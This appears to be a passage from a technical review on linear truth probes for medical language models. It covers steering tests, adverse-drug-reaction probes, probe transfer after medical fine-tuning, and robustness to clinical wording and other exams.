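They tested the last two by steering. They cut a claim off before its final part, as in "Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of", and moved the last token's hidden state up or down the probe's direction. They then measured the change in the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length. The effect is the difference between the two:

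effect = (correct up − correct down) − (random up − random down)

Suppose the upward push raises the correct ending's log-probability by 0.8 and the downward push lowers it by 0.6, while the random ending changes by +0.3 and −0.1. The difference between the two pushes is 1.4 for the correct ending and 0.4 for the random one, so the effect is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0. Subtracting the random ending's difference removes any disturbance that shifts all words alike. To compare models, the researchers divided the effect by the standard deviation of the variation their statistical model left unexplained. If that standard deviation were 2.3, the normalised effect would be 0.43.

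Across 48 combinations of model and dataset, the strongest push gave an average normalised effect of 0.439 for sAwMIL (95% confidence interval 0.357 to 0.520) and 0.155 for difference of means (0.116 to 0.193). The effect was statistically significant in 41 combinations for sAwMIL and 24 for difference of means. The weaker results for difference of means are in tension with Marks and Tegmark's finding that a difference-of-means direction could make Llama-2 treat false statements as true. Difference of means seems to find a direction that the model uses in some settings but not others.

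The test is of limited use to a builder for two reasons. The normalised effect ignores sign, so a push that made the correct ending less likely when it should have made it more likely would count as a success. A large steering effect also doesn't mean that a method classifies claims well. Another two-way method, which fits separate directions for truth and for negation, had an effect of 0.411, almost as large as sAwMIL's, but classified claims much less well. For a monitor that only raises flags, performance on new claims matters more than the ability to change the model's output.

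### Checking that the signal comes from training

A control that takes less work is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and fit the probe again. Bao and colleagues ran this control on Llama-3.1-8B with simple statements about animals, training the probes on 70% of the statements and testing on the rest. Their four kinds of probe all reached AUROCs of 1.0 on the trained model, but only 0.50 to 0.58 on the random one. The probes therefore did not separate the statements just by fitting arbitrary numbers, which is a risk when a probe has thousands of weights.

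The control doesn't show that the trained model's signal represents truth. Training also teaches a model which words go together, so a probe that detects only the association between an animal and its class would pass. A random network may also scramble the wording enough to hide even an obvious verbal clue, so the builder still needs the text-only baseline. The experiment should be easy to repeat with drug claims because it needs no new labels.

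### Probing for adverse drug reactions

A probe can also look for a drug's known harms, and it may not need a claim to do so. In *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) gave the general-purpose model Gemma-2-9b-it only the names of drugs. They used 399 drug-reaction pairs from an established reference set, which had good evidence that the drug causes the reaction for 165 pairs and no such evidence for the other 234. The reactions were acute kidney injury, acute liver injury, heart attack and bleeding in the upper digestive tract.

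They first passed the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each state of 3,584 numbers as 131,072 features, most of them zero. Each feature is meant to correspond to one recognisable concept. When a name spanned several tokens, they kept each feature's highest value across those tokens. They then fitted a logistic regression for each reaction, penalising the absolute size of the weights. This penalty sets most weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of features to inspect.

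Probes trained on autoencoder features from layer 9 of 42 had an AUROC of 0.957 for kidney injury, 0.902 for liver injury, 0.954 for heart attack and 0.963 for bleeding, averaged over repeated five-fold cross-validation. Asking the model a yes-or-no question about each drug-reaction pair did significantly worse for every reaction except liver injury, although the researchers had done little to improve the prompt. Small neural networks reading the raw hidden states did about as well as the autoencoder features, so a builder who doesn't need to inspect the features can skip the autoencoder. The features were also not easy to interpret, since only 46.6% had any connection with science, and one in the kidney injury model responded to references to footwear and ankles.

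These high scores measure how well the probe sorts drug names into two groups, not whether a claim is true. The probe is never given a sentence about kidney injury, and it needs new labels and a new fit for every reaction. It also can't detect a false statement about when the reaction occurs, at what dose or in which patients.

The probe may also do well just by recognising drug classes. Drugs in the same class often share risks and name endings, and random cross-validation can put one member in the training set and its close relatives in the test set. Recognising the class would still help a monitor, since class is often a good guide to risk, but it would mislead for a drug that is safer or more dangerous than its relatives. A builder could test for this by holding out whole classes, or by training a text-only classifier on the letters of each name. With only about 100 drugs per reaction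 on average, holding out a class would leave few positive examples to learn from, so the builder would first need a larger reference set.

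## Testing whether the signal survives medical fine-tuning

When a probe trained on the original model does badly on the medical model, fine-tuning may have weakened the veracity signal or only moved it elsewhere in the activations. The builder cannot tell which has happened from the old probe's score alone.

### Four combinations of probe and model

A better test fits one probe to each model on the same labelled claims, then applies each probe to the hidden states of both models.

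| | Applied to the parent model | Applied to the medical model |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe fitted to the parent** | Baseline: how strong the signal was before medical training | Carried-over probe: whether the old direction still separates true from false |
| **Probe fitted to the medical model** | Reverse transfer: whether the medical model's direction already worked in the parent | Refitted probe: whether the medical model has a readable signal at all |

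Suppose the baseline AUROC is 0.90. If the carried-over probe scores 0.62 and the refitted probe 0.89, the signal is still present but the model represents it differently, and the builder should refit. If both score about 0.62, fine-tuning has weakened the signal or made it undetectable by a linear probe, and refitting will not help. The gap between the two scores on the medical model shows how much AUROC the builder loses by keeping the old probe, because both scores come from the same claims and the same hidden states. Comparing the carried-over score with the baseline can miss this loss, since the old probe may still score 0.90 when a refitted one would reach 0.95.

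Reverse transfer, which tests the medical model's probe on the parent model, helps to show what fine-tuning did. If the parent's probe works on the medical model but the medical model's probe fails on the parent, fine-tuning has probably added to the old representation instead of replacing it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar asymmetry between general models and their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers ran a false statement through one model and swapped in the other model's hidden states for a matching true statement. Hidden states from the original model nearly always moved the tuned model's answer towards "true", but swaps in the other direction often failed. The tuned models could still use the old representations of facts and had also developed new ones.

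The angle θ between the two truth directions is a useful extra measurement:

cos θ = (w_parent · w_medical) / (‖w_parent‖ ‖w_medical‖)

An angle of 0° between the two probes means they read the same direction, and 90° means they have nothing in common. The angle depends heavily on how the builder measures it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four general models with versions that developers had trained further. Its probes detect harmful requests, not false claims. In the distilled versions, the difference-of-means direction had turned by 30° to 35°. The weights of the logistic-regression probes differed by about 40° to 48°, but some of that difference may be fitting noise, since two probes fitted to different halves of one dataset also disagree.

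A builder should therefore compute the direction in both the original and fine-tuned models as a difference of means, using the same layer and the same claims. They should then compare the angle between these two directions with the angle between two directions fitted to separate halves of the claims on one model. The hidden states need rescaling first because a few coordinates have very large values. Without rescaling, Tsatsos's cosines for one model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out.

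### Refitted probes on two medical Llama models

The 16 models that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested on drug claims include two medical ones, Med42-8B and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, which ContactDoctor released in August 2024. They fitted new probes to each model, so their results are evidence about whether the signal exists, not about whether a probe fitted before fine-tuning still works afterward. The table compares the two medical models with their closest relatives among the 16, using Matthews correlations on drug claims.

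| Probe | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, chat | Med42-8B | Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way, separate directions for truth and negation | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Two-way, based on principal components | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Three-way SVM on the last token | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| sAwMIL, trained on cities and tested on drugs | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

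In the first row, the apparent effect of medical fine-tuning depends on the model chosen for comparison. Compared with the Llama-3-8B base model, Med42 is 0.12 higher and Bio-Medical-Llama is level. Compared with the Llama 3.1 chat model, Med42 is about level and Bio-Medical-Llama is 0.15 lower. Neither comparison is fair, because both medical models were most likely fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, which is not among the 16 models.

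The SVM's scores are steadier, ranging from 0.81 to 0.84, and the 95% confidence intervals of all four models overlap. Part of each score comes from recognising claims about invented drugs, perhaps by their spelling, but a probe that identified all of those claims and guessed on the rest would score only about 0.30. A probe that identified all of them and scored 0.81 would have classified about 86% of the claims about real drugs correctly, or about 89% if it scored 0.84. Both medical models therefore have a readable signal for drug claims.

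The same study includes six base models and their chat versions, which show how much ordinary chat training changes these scores. The SVM's score on drug claims fell by 0.01 or 0.02 in four pairs, stayed the same in one, and fell by 0.08 in Gemma-7B. Med42 and Bio-Medical-Llama score 0.01 and 0.03 below the Llama-3-8B base model, so by this measure the drops after medical training are within the range seen after chat training.

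The last row of the table shows a harder test, in which the probe learns from claims about cities and must then classify claims about drugs. Chat training raised that score by 0.15 to 0.24 in five of the six pairs and lowered it by 0.12 in Gemma-7B. Med42 scores 0.16 higher than the Llama-3-8B base model, which is within that range, but Bio-Medical-Llama scores no higher than the base model. If Bio-Medical-Llama's developers started from the chat version, that version probably scored higher than 0.62, and the medical training may have lowered the score again. If they started from the base model, the medical training did not lower the score. Fitting the same probe to the chat version of Llama-3-8B would help to settle this.

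The two medical models differ by 0.16 on this test and by 0.13 in the first row, so the label "medical" does not predict how well a probe will work on a model. Tayebi Arasteh also found that medical training made no reliable difference to how well probes identified evidence grades. The details of the training probably matter more than the label. Berkowitz and colleagues probed a general Gemma model for adverse reactions, so their results cannot be added to this comparison.

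Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also chose the best layer separately for each model and probe. The SVM did best at layer 14 in Llama-3-8B and Bio-Medical-Llama but at layer 25 in Med42. This difference may be due to chance rather than a shift in the signal, since scores can be nearly flat across many layers. Still, these scores cannot be used to predict how a carried-over probe would do, because a probe fitted at layer 14 of the parent has to read layer 14 of the medical model, even if another layer would now be better.

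### Carried-over probes after other kinds of training

The closest evidence on whether truth probes carry over after fine-tuning comes from general-purpose models. Du and colleagues used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, one with only supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's fully instruction-tuned version. They computed a difference-of-means direction from five sets of simple statements and tested it on a sixth, rotating which set was held out. The sets covered cities, Spanish-English translations, inventors, animals, chemical symbols and miscellaneous facts.

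The probe trained on the original model worked as well on the instruction-tuned model as a refitted probe, with average accuracies over the six topics of 93.2% and 92.7% respectively. On single topics, the original probe ranged from 3.8 points ahead (translations) to 2.3 points behind (animals). It was sometimes ahead because both probes were tested on a topic they had not been trained on, and the original model's direction sometimes generalised better. Experiments with Mistral models led to the same conclusion.

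Adding or subtracting the old direction also switched the tuned models' answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as using a direction computed from the tuned model itself.

This is encouraging, but the probe had an easier task than a monitor would. Each prompt showed four labelled examples and then a new statement, and the probe read the last token, just before the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". The probe may have been detecting the answer the model was about to give. A monitor would have to check a dosage in the middle of an ordinary reply, without such a prompt.

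The statements were also simple facts that instruction tuning is not meant to change, whereas medical training is meant to change what a model outputs about drugs. Du and colleagues found that a direction can stop working when training targets the behaviour it controls. Instruction tuning, for example, teaches models to refuse harmful requests. In Llama, adding the instruction-tuned model's own refusal direction made the tuned model refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the original model's direction made it refuse only 8%. A probe could therefore carry over well for cities and chemical symbols but badly for drug claims, so a builder has to test it on drug claims.

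Fitting the parent model's probe to several kinds of medical claim would be an easy precaution and may help it keep working after fine-tuning. Du and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that a truth direction becomes more robust when it is fitted to more datasets. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that a universal "truthfulness hyperplane" might exist, meaning a single flat boundary between true and false statements on any subject. Their result concerns robustness to new datasets, however, not to retraining the model.

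Tsatsos tested heavier retraining. Each of the four original models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, had an instruction-tuned successor and another distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had made the distilled versions by fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples curated with R1. The probes learned to separate safe from unsafe requests using 450 prompts, with alarming words in both kinds of request, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

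The table gives averages over the six topics for Du and colleagues and over the four model families for Tsatsos.

| Training after the original model | What the probe detects | Old probe on original model | Carried-over probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (Du and colleagues) | False general statements | 89.5% accuracy | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Full instruction tuning (Du and colleagues) | False general statements | 89.5% accuracy | 93.2% | 92.7% |
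| Instruction tuning (Tsatsos) | Harmful requests | 0.90 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Distillation (Tsatsos) | Harmful requests | 0.90 AUROC | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Tsatsos stresses that the carried-over probes scored almost as well as they had on the original models. Refitting would still have improved their scores in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. On a second set of prompts from another source, it improved scores by as much as 0.06 for two of the instruction-tuned models. These losses are small, and some hospitals would find them acceptable if it meant they didn't have to refit.

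The alarm threshold carried over less well than the ranking. On prompts that sound harmful but are benign, the original probes raised false alarms 29% to 42% of the time at their default threshold, and 38% to 68% of the time when applied to the distilled models at the same threshold. AUROC does not measure this shift, so a builder who keeps an old probe after an update should recheck its threshold even if the AUROC has not changed.

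How far these results apply to a medical model depends on how it was trained. Med42's supervised fine-tuning and preference training resemble instruction tuning, which both studies cover. MedGemma was trained partly by distillation, like the DeepSeek versions, but it learned to match a larger model's token probabilities, while they learned from written examples. Reinforcement learning alone may change little. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, models trained that way had hidden states almost identical to the originals', and the old probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. An old probe might transfer similarly well to HuatuoGPT-3, which also uses reinforcement learning alone, unless its training was much longer or stronger. Neither study covers continued pretraining on billions of tokens, so the evidence is weakest for models like Meditron.

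### How a probe can work after the direction has turned

A small example shows why a probe loses so little when the direction it reads has turned by 30°. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, true claims average (1, 0), false claims average (−1, 0), and individual claims scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe that reads the first number has an AUROC of 0.92.

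If fine-tuning turns the line between the averages by 30°, they become (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). The old probe uses only the first number, where 87% of the gap remains, so its AUROC falls only to 0.89. A turn of 60° would lower it to 0.76, and a turn of 90° would lower it to 0.5, which is chance.

For two groups with equal, bell-shaped scatter, the general formula is:

d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC of the refitted probe)

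AUROC of the carried-over probe = Φ(d′ cos θ / √2)

Here d′ is the gap between the groups in standard deviations, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal curve. For the distilled Llama model, the refitted probe's AUROC was 0.930 and the angle was 35.1°. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.886 for the carried-over probe, and Tsatsos measured 0.897.

The old probe may score as well as before if fine-tuning adds a difference without removing the old one. In the example, the averages could move to (1, 0.58) and (−1, −0.58). That is also a turn of 30°, but the gap in the first number is unchanged, so the old probe still scores 0.92. A refitted probe could use both numbers and would score 0.95. Tsatsos's results look similar, with old probes holding steady while refitted probes improved.

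The carried-over probes on the distilled models also did slightly better than the formula predicts, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation that a refitted probe found rather than the predicted 82% to 86%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn was in directions the probe's weights ignore, but treats the pattern as exploratory because it rests on four model families.

The angle is a poor pass-or-fail test. In Tsatsos's data, AUROC changed by +0.006 and +0.027 for the two smallest turns (about 17°), and by between −0.011 and +0.010 for turns of more than 30°. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating long prompts from short ones, turned by similar amounts under distillation. A large angle may only show that fine-tuning changed the model's hidden states in general. A builder with labelled claims should measure the carried-over probe's accuracy directly and use the angle to help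 explain the result.

### Whether the same parts of the model hold the signal

A carried-over probe is more likely to work if fine-tuning leaves the relevant parts of the model mostly unchanged. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, looked for those parts among attention heads, the components of a layer that draw information selectively from earlier tokens. They gave each model a passage or image, a question and an answer, and trained a separate probe on every head to tell whether the answer was correct or hallucinated given that context. Each probe's accuracy is its head's "truth score".

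Heads that scored well in a general model also tended to score well in the image-reading models built from it. With comparable test data, the correlations were between about 0.77 and 0.98. With different datasets for the two models, the correlations between Vicuna-7B and its descendants fell to between 0.51 and 0.64, still well above the 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning had barely changed the attention weights in the Vicuna family, with an average difference of about 0.03, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

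Choi and colleagues trained new probes for each model, so these correlations show that the same heads carry useful information before and after fine-tuning. A probe trained on the parent model might still fail on the fine-tuned one, because a head can remain informative while the direction that encodes the information changes. Builders refitting a probe could save work by starting with the heads that were informative in the parent.

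In one of their experiments, the researchers took truth scores from Mistral-7B-Instruct, computed on only 292 general-knowledge examples, and used them to strengthen the high-scoring heads in LLaVA-Med, a model derived from Mistral that answers questions about medical images. Accuracy on 500 questions about COVID-19 lung scans rose from 48.8% to 55.0%. If the two sets of answers were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about six points, so the gain could be mostly chance. The result is some evidence that the same heads matter after medical training, but the experiment changed the model's answers and did not test a probe on medical claims.

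The truth scores are most relevant to notes and summaries, because they measure whether an answer fits the context the model was given. A monitor that checks drug facts without a source document must rely on the model's stored knowledge, which may depend on other attention heads.

### When better separation is only a trace of the training

A refitted probe sometimes separates true from false better after fine-tuning than before. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows how easily one can wrongly conclude from this that training made the signal stronger.

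Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Both versions used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. A linear probe could tell the hidden states of the two versions apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in all five models. Before fine-tuning, the best probes on the same task scored between 0.72 and 0.84.

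As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions of each model on random portions of data unrelated to right and wrong answers. A probe distinguished those versions almost perfectly too, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. Every round of fine-tuning seems to change the hidden states in a distinctive way, so the first probe could have scored well just by detecting which version produced them.

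The probe also failed on reworded questions, where its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari notes that the fine-tuning settings in that experiment may have differed from those in the main one, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The direction in the fingerprint control was nearly perpendicular to the direction separating right from wrong answers, which Zolfaghari takes as some evidence that the two are distinct. As with the evidence grades, this is weak evidence in a space of thousands of dimensions.

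Builders should avoid training a single probe on true claims from one model and false claims from another, because the probe can then predict the label by recognizing each model's fingerprint in the hidden states. A probe fitted to one medical model avoids this problem because all the hidden states carry the same fingerprint.

Developers mostly train medical models on correct statements, so the training data may include a test set's true claims but none of its false ones. The refitted probe could then learn to recognise familiar sentences rather than true ones. A builder can check for this by rewording every test claim and, if the developer has published the fine-tuning data, by using claims about drugs that do not appear in it.

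We also cannot tell from Zolfaghari's models whether a truth signal survives training on wrong answers. This matters for medical models whose training answers come from another language model and may contain errors. Testing it would require fitting a truth probe on the activations of the version trained on wrong answers, then checking the probe on claims that version was not trained on.

### An experiment that would settle the question

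Each of the studies above answers part of the question. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad refitted probes to medical models, Du and colleagues transferred truth probes between general models, and Tsatsos measured angles for a different property. A direct test would fit one probe on a medical model and another on its exact parent, then test each probe on both models using drug claims.

Med42-8B is a good first choice because its refitted scores are already published. The builder should confirm its parent model with the developer rather than infer it from the name. Meditron and Llama-2 would make a good second pair because Meditron was made by continued pretraining, the kind of medical training with the least evidence. A hospital that plans to deploy MedGemma should test it against the Gemma 3 model it came from.

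Both models should receive exactly the same text, without chat formatting, so that the tokens match. The drug claims described earlier, including the negated ones, would work, with all claims about a drug kept in the same split. The builder fits both probes to the same training claims and picks the layer using the parent's results on the validation claims. Reporting results for every layer as well would show whether the signal moved to a different one. If the parent's probe rescales hidden states, the builder must transfer its scaling constants along with its weights to the fine-tuned model.

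Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. A text-only classifier would show how much of each score comes from wording. A copy of the parent model, fine-tuned for the same number of steps on non-medical text, would show how much of any change comes from medical content rather than from fine-tuning in general.

A probe could have a high average score and still fail on the claims that matter most, those where medical training changed the model's answer, because training leaves most answers as they were. The builder should therefore ask the original and fine-tuned models about each claim in several wordings and sort the claims by the models' answers. Only answers that stay the same across wordings should count, because Alkaeed and colleagues found that rewording a question often changes a model's answer.

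| Parent's answer | Medical model's answer | What the probe scores would show |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Whether the probes work on knowledge that fine-tuning left alone |
| Wrong | Right | Whether the old probe can read facts the model learned in medical training |
| Right | Wrong | Whether the hidden states still hold information that the answer has lost |
| Wrong | Wrong | Whether the probes follow an error that both models share |

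The claims that the model got right before fine-tuning and wrong afterward matter most for a monitor. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning damages facts without erasing them, and these claims would test whether a probe can still read the damaged facts. If the AUROC within this group falls below 0.5, the probe is following the medical model's wrong answers and will score the errors that fine-tuning introduced as reliable.

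Suppose 100 of 2,000 test claims went from right to wrong after fine-tuning, and the probe is 90% accurate on the other 1,900 but only 20% accurate on those 100. Its overall accuracy is 86.5%, which looks like a mild decline. With only 100 changed claims, the margin of error for that group is about eight points, small enough to detect a failure this large but not a subtle one. The builder may need to screen many thousands of claims to find enough that changed.

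The result would also show when refitting the probe is worth the trouble. Refitting takes little work for claims labelled from a drug reference, because the labels don't depend on the model. The builder can run the same claims through the updated model and fit a new probe using the existing labels. But if the labels are for the model's own answers, an update changes those answers, and someone with clinical training has to judge the new ones. A probe that carries over reliably would save the most work in that case.

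## Testing the probe on clinical wording, other specialties and other datasets

Researchers usually test a probe on claims from the same pool as its training claims. Both sets then share a sentence template, a mix of subjects and a method for making the false claims, and the probe can score well by relying on any of these. Hospital text differs in all three. A probe trained on sentences like "Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of insomnia" may have to classify "pt on zolpidem 5 mg nocte, sleeping better", in a specialty that its training claims barely covered. The false claims will also be the language model's own mistakes, rather than sentences in which a program swapped one disease for another.

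Suppose the probe's AUROC falls from 0.90 on the test set to 0.65 on discharge letters. If the wording caused the fall, the builder can add clinical notes to the training set. If the letters cover specialties missing from the training set, the builder needs labelled claims from those specialties. If the letters contain a different kind of false claim, neither remedy will help much, and the builder has to collect real errors. The builder can't tell these causes apart from a single score, so a useful test changes one factor and holds the others fixed. Mishra and colleagues designed their study of medical exam questions this way.

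### Changing the style, the specialty and the exam

The test set started with 500 MedQA questions, each paired once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each of these 1,000 pairs in four styles, which gave 4,000 texts. The styles were a textbook question, a clinical note, colloquial language and a patient's plain prose. For example, a textbook question about the most common cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" as a clinical note and "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" in the colloquial style.

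Each prompt asked the model whether the answer was medically correct, and a logistic-regression probe read the hidden state at the last token of that question. The researchers trained the probe on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on all four versions of the other 100. The four general models were two Gemma models (2 and 4 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. On textbook wording, AUROC ranged from 0.733 for the smallest model to 0.802 for the largest. The table gives averages over the four models.

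| What changed from the training questions | AUROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: new MedQA questions in textbook style | 0.775 | none |
| Style: patient | 0.728 | 0.047 |
| Style: colloquial | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Style: clinical note | 0.631 | 0.144 |
| Specialty (own baseline of 0.784) | 0.753 | 0.031 |
| Exam: medical subjects of MMLU | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Exam: MedMCQA | 0.561 | 0.21 |

The average loss from a change of style was 0.095, and in every model the probe did worst on notes, the style closest to hospital records. Losses were larger for styles with higher perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Perplexity averaged 8.6 for the textbook style, 13.1 for patient, 51.6 for colloquial and 62.0 for notes. With a different rewriting model, Gemini 3 Flash, the average loss was similar, at 0.079 on 100 questions.

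A builder should expect a larger loss than 0.095. Mishra and colleagues got that figure by using whichever layer worked best for each style, which requires labelled test data in every style. When they chose one layer per model from textbook questions alone, the loss rose to 0.160. That is the fairer figure to compare with the losses on other exams, because they also chose the layer for those tests from textbook questions. It is larger than the loss on MMLU, which weakens their conclusion that the probe largely withstands changes of style but not changes of dataset.

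The specialty result is more reassuring. Of the 500 questions, 351 were labelled with one of 15 specialties. The researchers trained the probe on seven specialties and tested it on the other eight, using five random splits, and AUROC fell by an average of only 0.031. Performance varied widely between specialties, however. Across all models and styles, AUROC was 0.86 in nephrology but only 0.71 in rheumatology. The researchers suggest that kidney disease has a distinctive vocabulary, while rheumatology shares symptoms such as fatigue and joint pain with other fields. They offer a similar explanation for the surprising finding that the probe did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones in all 16 combinations of model and style. Only 38 questions concerned a rare disease, so the size of that advantage is uncertain. A text-only classifier would show how much of the advantage comes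 from vocabulary.

### Why the probe failed on another exam

MedMCQA consists of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and MMLU is a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. The MedQA probe scored 0.561 on MedMCQA, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on MedMCQA also did poorly on MedQA, scoring 0.607. But a probe trained and tested on rewritten MedMCQA questions reached 0.766, so the models' hidden states do separate right from wrong answers in that dataset. The MedQA probe relied on a signal that is mostly missing from MedMCQA.

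Question format does not seem to explain the probe's poor transfer to MedMCQA, although MedQA presents long patient cases and MedMCQA questions average 14 words. Mishra and colleagues had Claude expand 100 MedMCQA questions into cases averaging 58 words, without changing either answer. For example, a short question about a bite mark on a forearm became a case about a 28-year-old woman in an emergency department. AUROC was 0.559 on the expanded questions, against 0.561 on the original dataset. The MMLU results also count against format as the cause, because the probe transferred better to the short clinical knowledge questions than to the long professional medicine cases (0.724 against 0.647, with the best layer for each model).

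The researchers also rule out style and specialty, because their worst-case estimate of the two effects together is 0.149, well short of 0.21. This argument is weaker than it looks, since using the style loss of 0.160 from the fixed layer raises the sum to about 0.19. Still, the experiment with the expanded questions suggests that the answers are responsible, because changing everything else made no difference. Exam writers choose wrong options to tempt candidates, and the researchers mainly suspect that MedMCQA's writers did this differently. The researchers did not measure how tempting the options were, so they infer this only by elimination.

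The way Claude rewrote the answers is another possible cause. Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, so a classifier that only counts words scores 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten text but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers. When Claude rewrote the MedMCQA answers as well as the questions, the MedQA probe's AUROC rose to 0.727. When the researchers trained and tested the probe on MedQA's original answer options, it scored only 0.653, about the same as on MMLU.

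These numbers suggest that much of the apparent drop on other exams comes from losing a cue that existed only in Claude's text. Mishra and colleagues argue that length does not affect their comparisons, because they built all the inputs in the same way. That holds for the comparisons of style and specialty but not for exams whose answers Claude never rewrote. Tempting wrong options may explain the remaining gap of about 0.09 between 0.653 and 0.561. Under either explanation, a probe used as a monitor can learn how someone produced the false claims, and its score will fall when the errors come from a different source.

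### Real patients and confident mistakes

To test the probe on human writing, the researchers took 84 Reddit questions that verified clinicians had answered. Claude extracted a correct claim from each reply and made a false version by changing as little as possible, for instance by swapping the drug or adding "not". The word-count classifier scored 0.51 on these pairs, so length did not distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

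On questions written by patients, the probe scored 0.695 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 on Llama-3-8B without retraining, close to its results on Claude's imitations of patients. It scored 0.606 on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.542 on the smallest model, where the confidence interval includes chance. For the larger models, this is the study's best evidence that the probe detects something other than exam conventions. However, Claude still wrote the claims.

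Mishra and colleagues also looked at the probe's most confident errors on Llama-3-8B, eight for each style. In seven of the 32, the probe had rejected a correct statement that contained a negation. In one of these, a patient with schizophrenia was producing breast milk, and the correct answer was that bromocriptine was unlikely to be the cause. The probe gave that answer a score of 0.000. Drug advice often contains negations ("do not take with alcohol"), so a monitor with this fault would flag many correct warnings.

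Another 14 errors were plausible answers that were wrong for the patient in question. One attributed a patient's worn finger joints to the immune system attacking the cartilage, which would fit rheumatoid arthritis but not the osteoarthritis in the question. The probe scored it 1.000. In the remaining 11 errors, the probe scored the wrong answer near 1 and the right answer near 0, which no alarm threshold can correct.

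### What helps, and what works as well without a probe

Training on a mix of all four styles raised AUROC by an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles and lowered it by at most 0.033 on textbook wording. The largest gains were on clinical notes, at 0.122 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.127 for Llama-3-8B. These gains are for a layer chosen on textbook questions. When both probes could use the best layer for each style, the average gain fell to about 0.03, so part of the original gain came from making up for a poor choice of layer.

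Training the probe on notes recovers only part of the loss on notes. A probe trained and tested on textbook wording scored 0.780. On notes, the textbook-trained probe scored 0.631 and a probe trained on notes scored 0.684, so only about a third of the loss came from a mismatch between training and test. For the patient style, a probe trained on patient wording scored 0.790, which removes the loss entirely.

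A simpler probe also helped with notes. At the layer chosen on textbook questions, the difference-of-means probe beat logistic regression on notes in all four models, by an average of 0.070. The researchers think logistic regression fits the textbook wording too closely. A small neural network added only 0.037 on average to the linear probe's score.

The probe has to beat methods that need no hidden states. Mishra and colleagues tried three:

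- Token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens as it answers. The probe's AUROC was 0.13 to 0.31 higher, depending on the model.
- Self-consistency, which samples three more answers and counts how many agree with the first. The probe was 0.06 to 0.11 higher.
- Asking the model whether the answer is correct and recording the probability of "yes". The probe was 0.05 and 0.04 higher on the two Gemma models, but within 0.01 on Qwen and level on Llama.

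Asking the model also held up better than the probe when the style changed, losing 0.063 on average. On clinical notes it beat the probe in all four models, by 0.004 to 0.031. The researchers say the probe still has a practical advantage because it gives a score before the model generates an answer. This advantage is small, since the same pass through the model already produces the probability of "yes". A hospital that can obtain that probability should start with it, and add a probe only if the probe does better on the hospital's own text.

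The raw scores had an average calibration error of 0.341, ranging from 0.231 on textbook wording to 0.400 on colloquial text. Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, lowered the average to 0.135, but only one of the 16 combinations of model and style got below the conventional limit of 0.05. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, lowered the average only to 0.234, probably because it was fitted on just 50 questions. The best alarm threshold for Llama-3-8B was 0.64 on textbook wording, 0.97 on patient wording, 1.00 on notes and 0.04 on colloquial text, so a threshold set on one kind of text can't be reused on another.

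### Two more sceptical studies

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the signal itself weakens when the wording becomes unfamiliar. They altered true and false statements from four general datasets with typos, stray punctuation, negation, inverted (Yoda-style) word order and translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a low score could not result from using a probe trained on different text.

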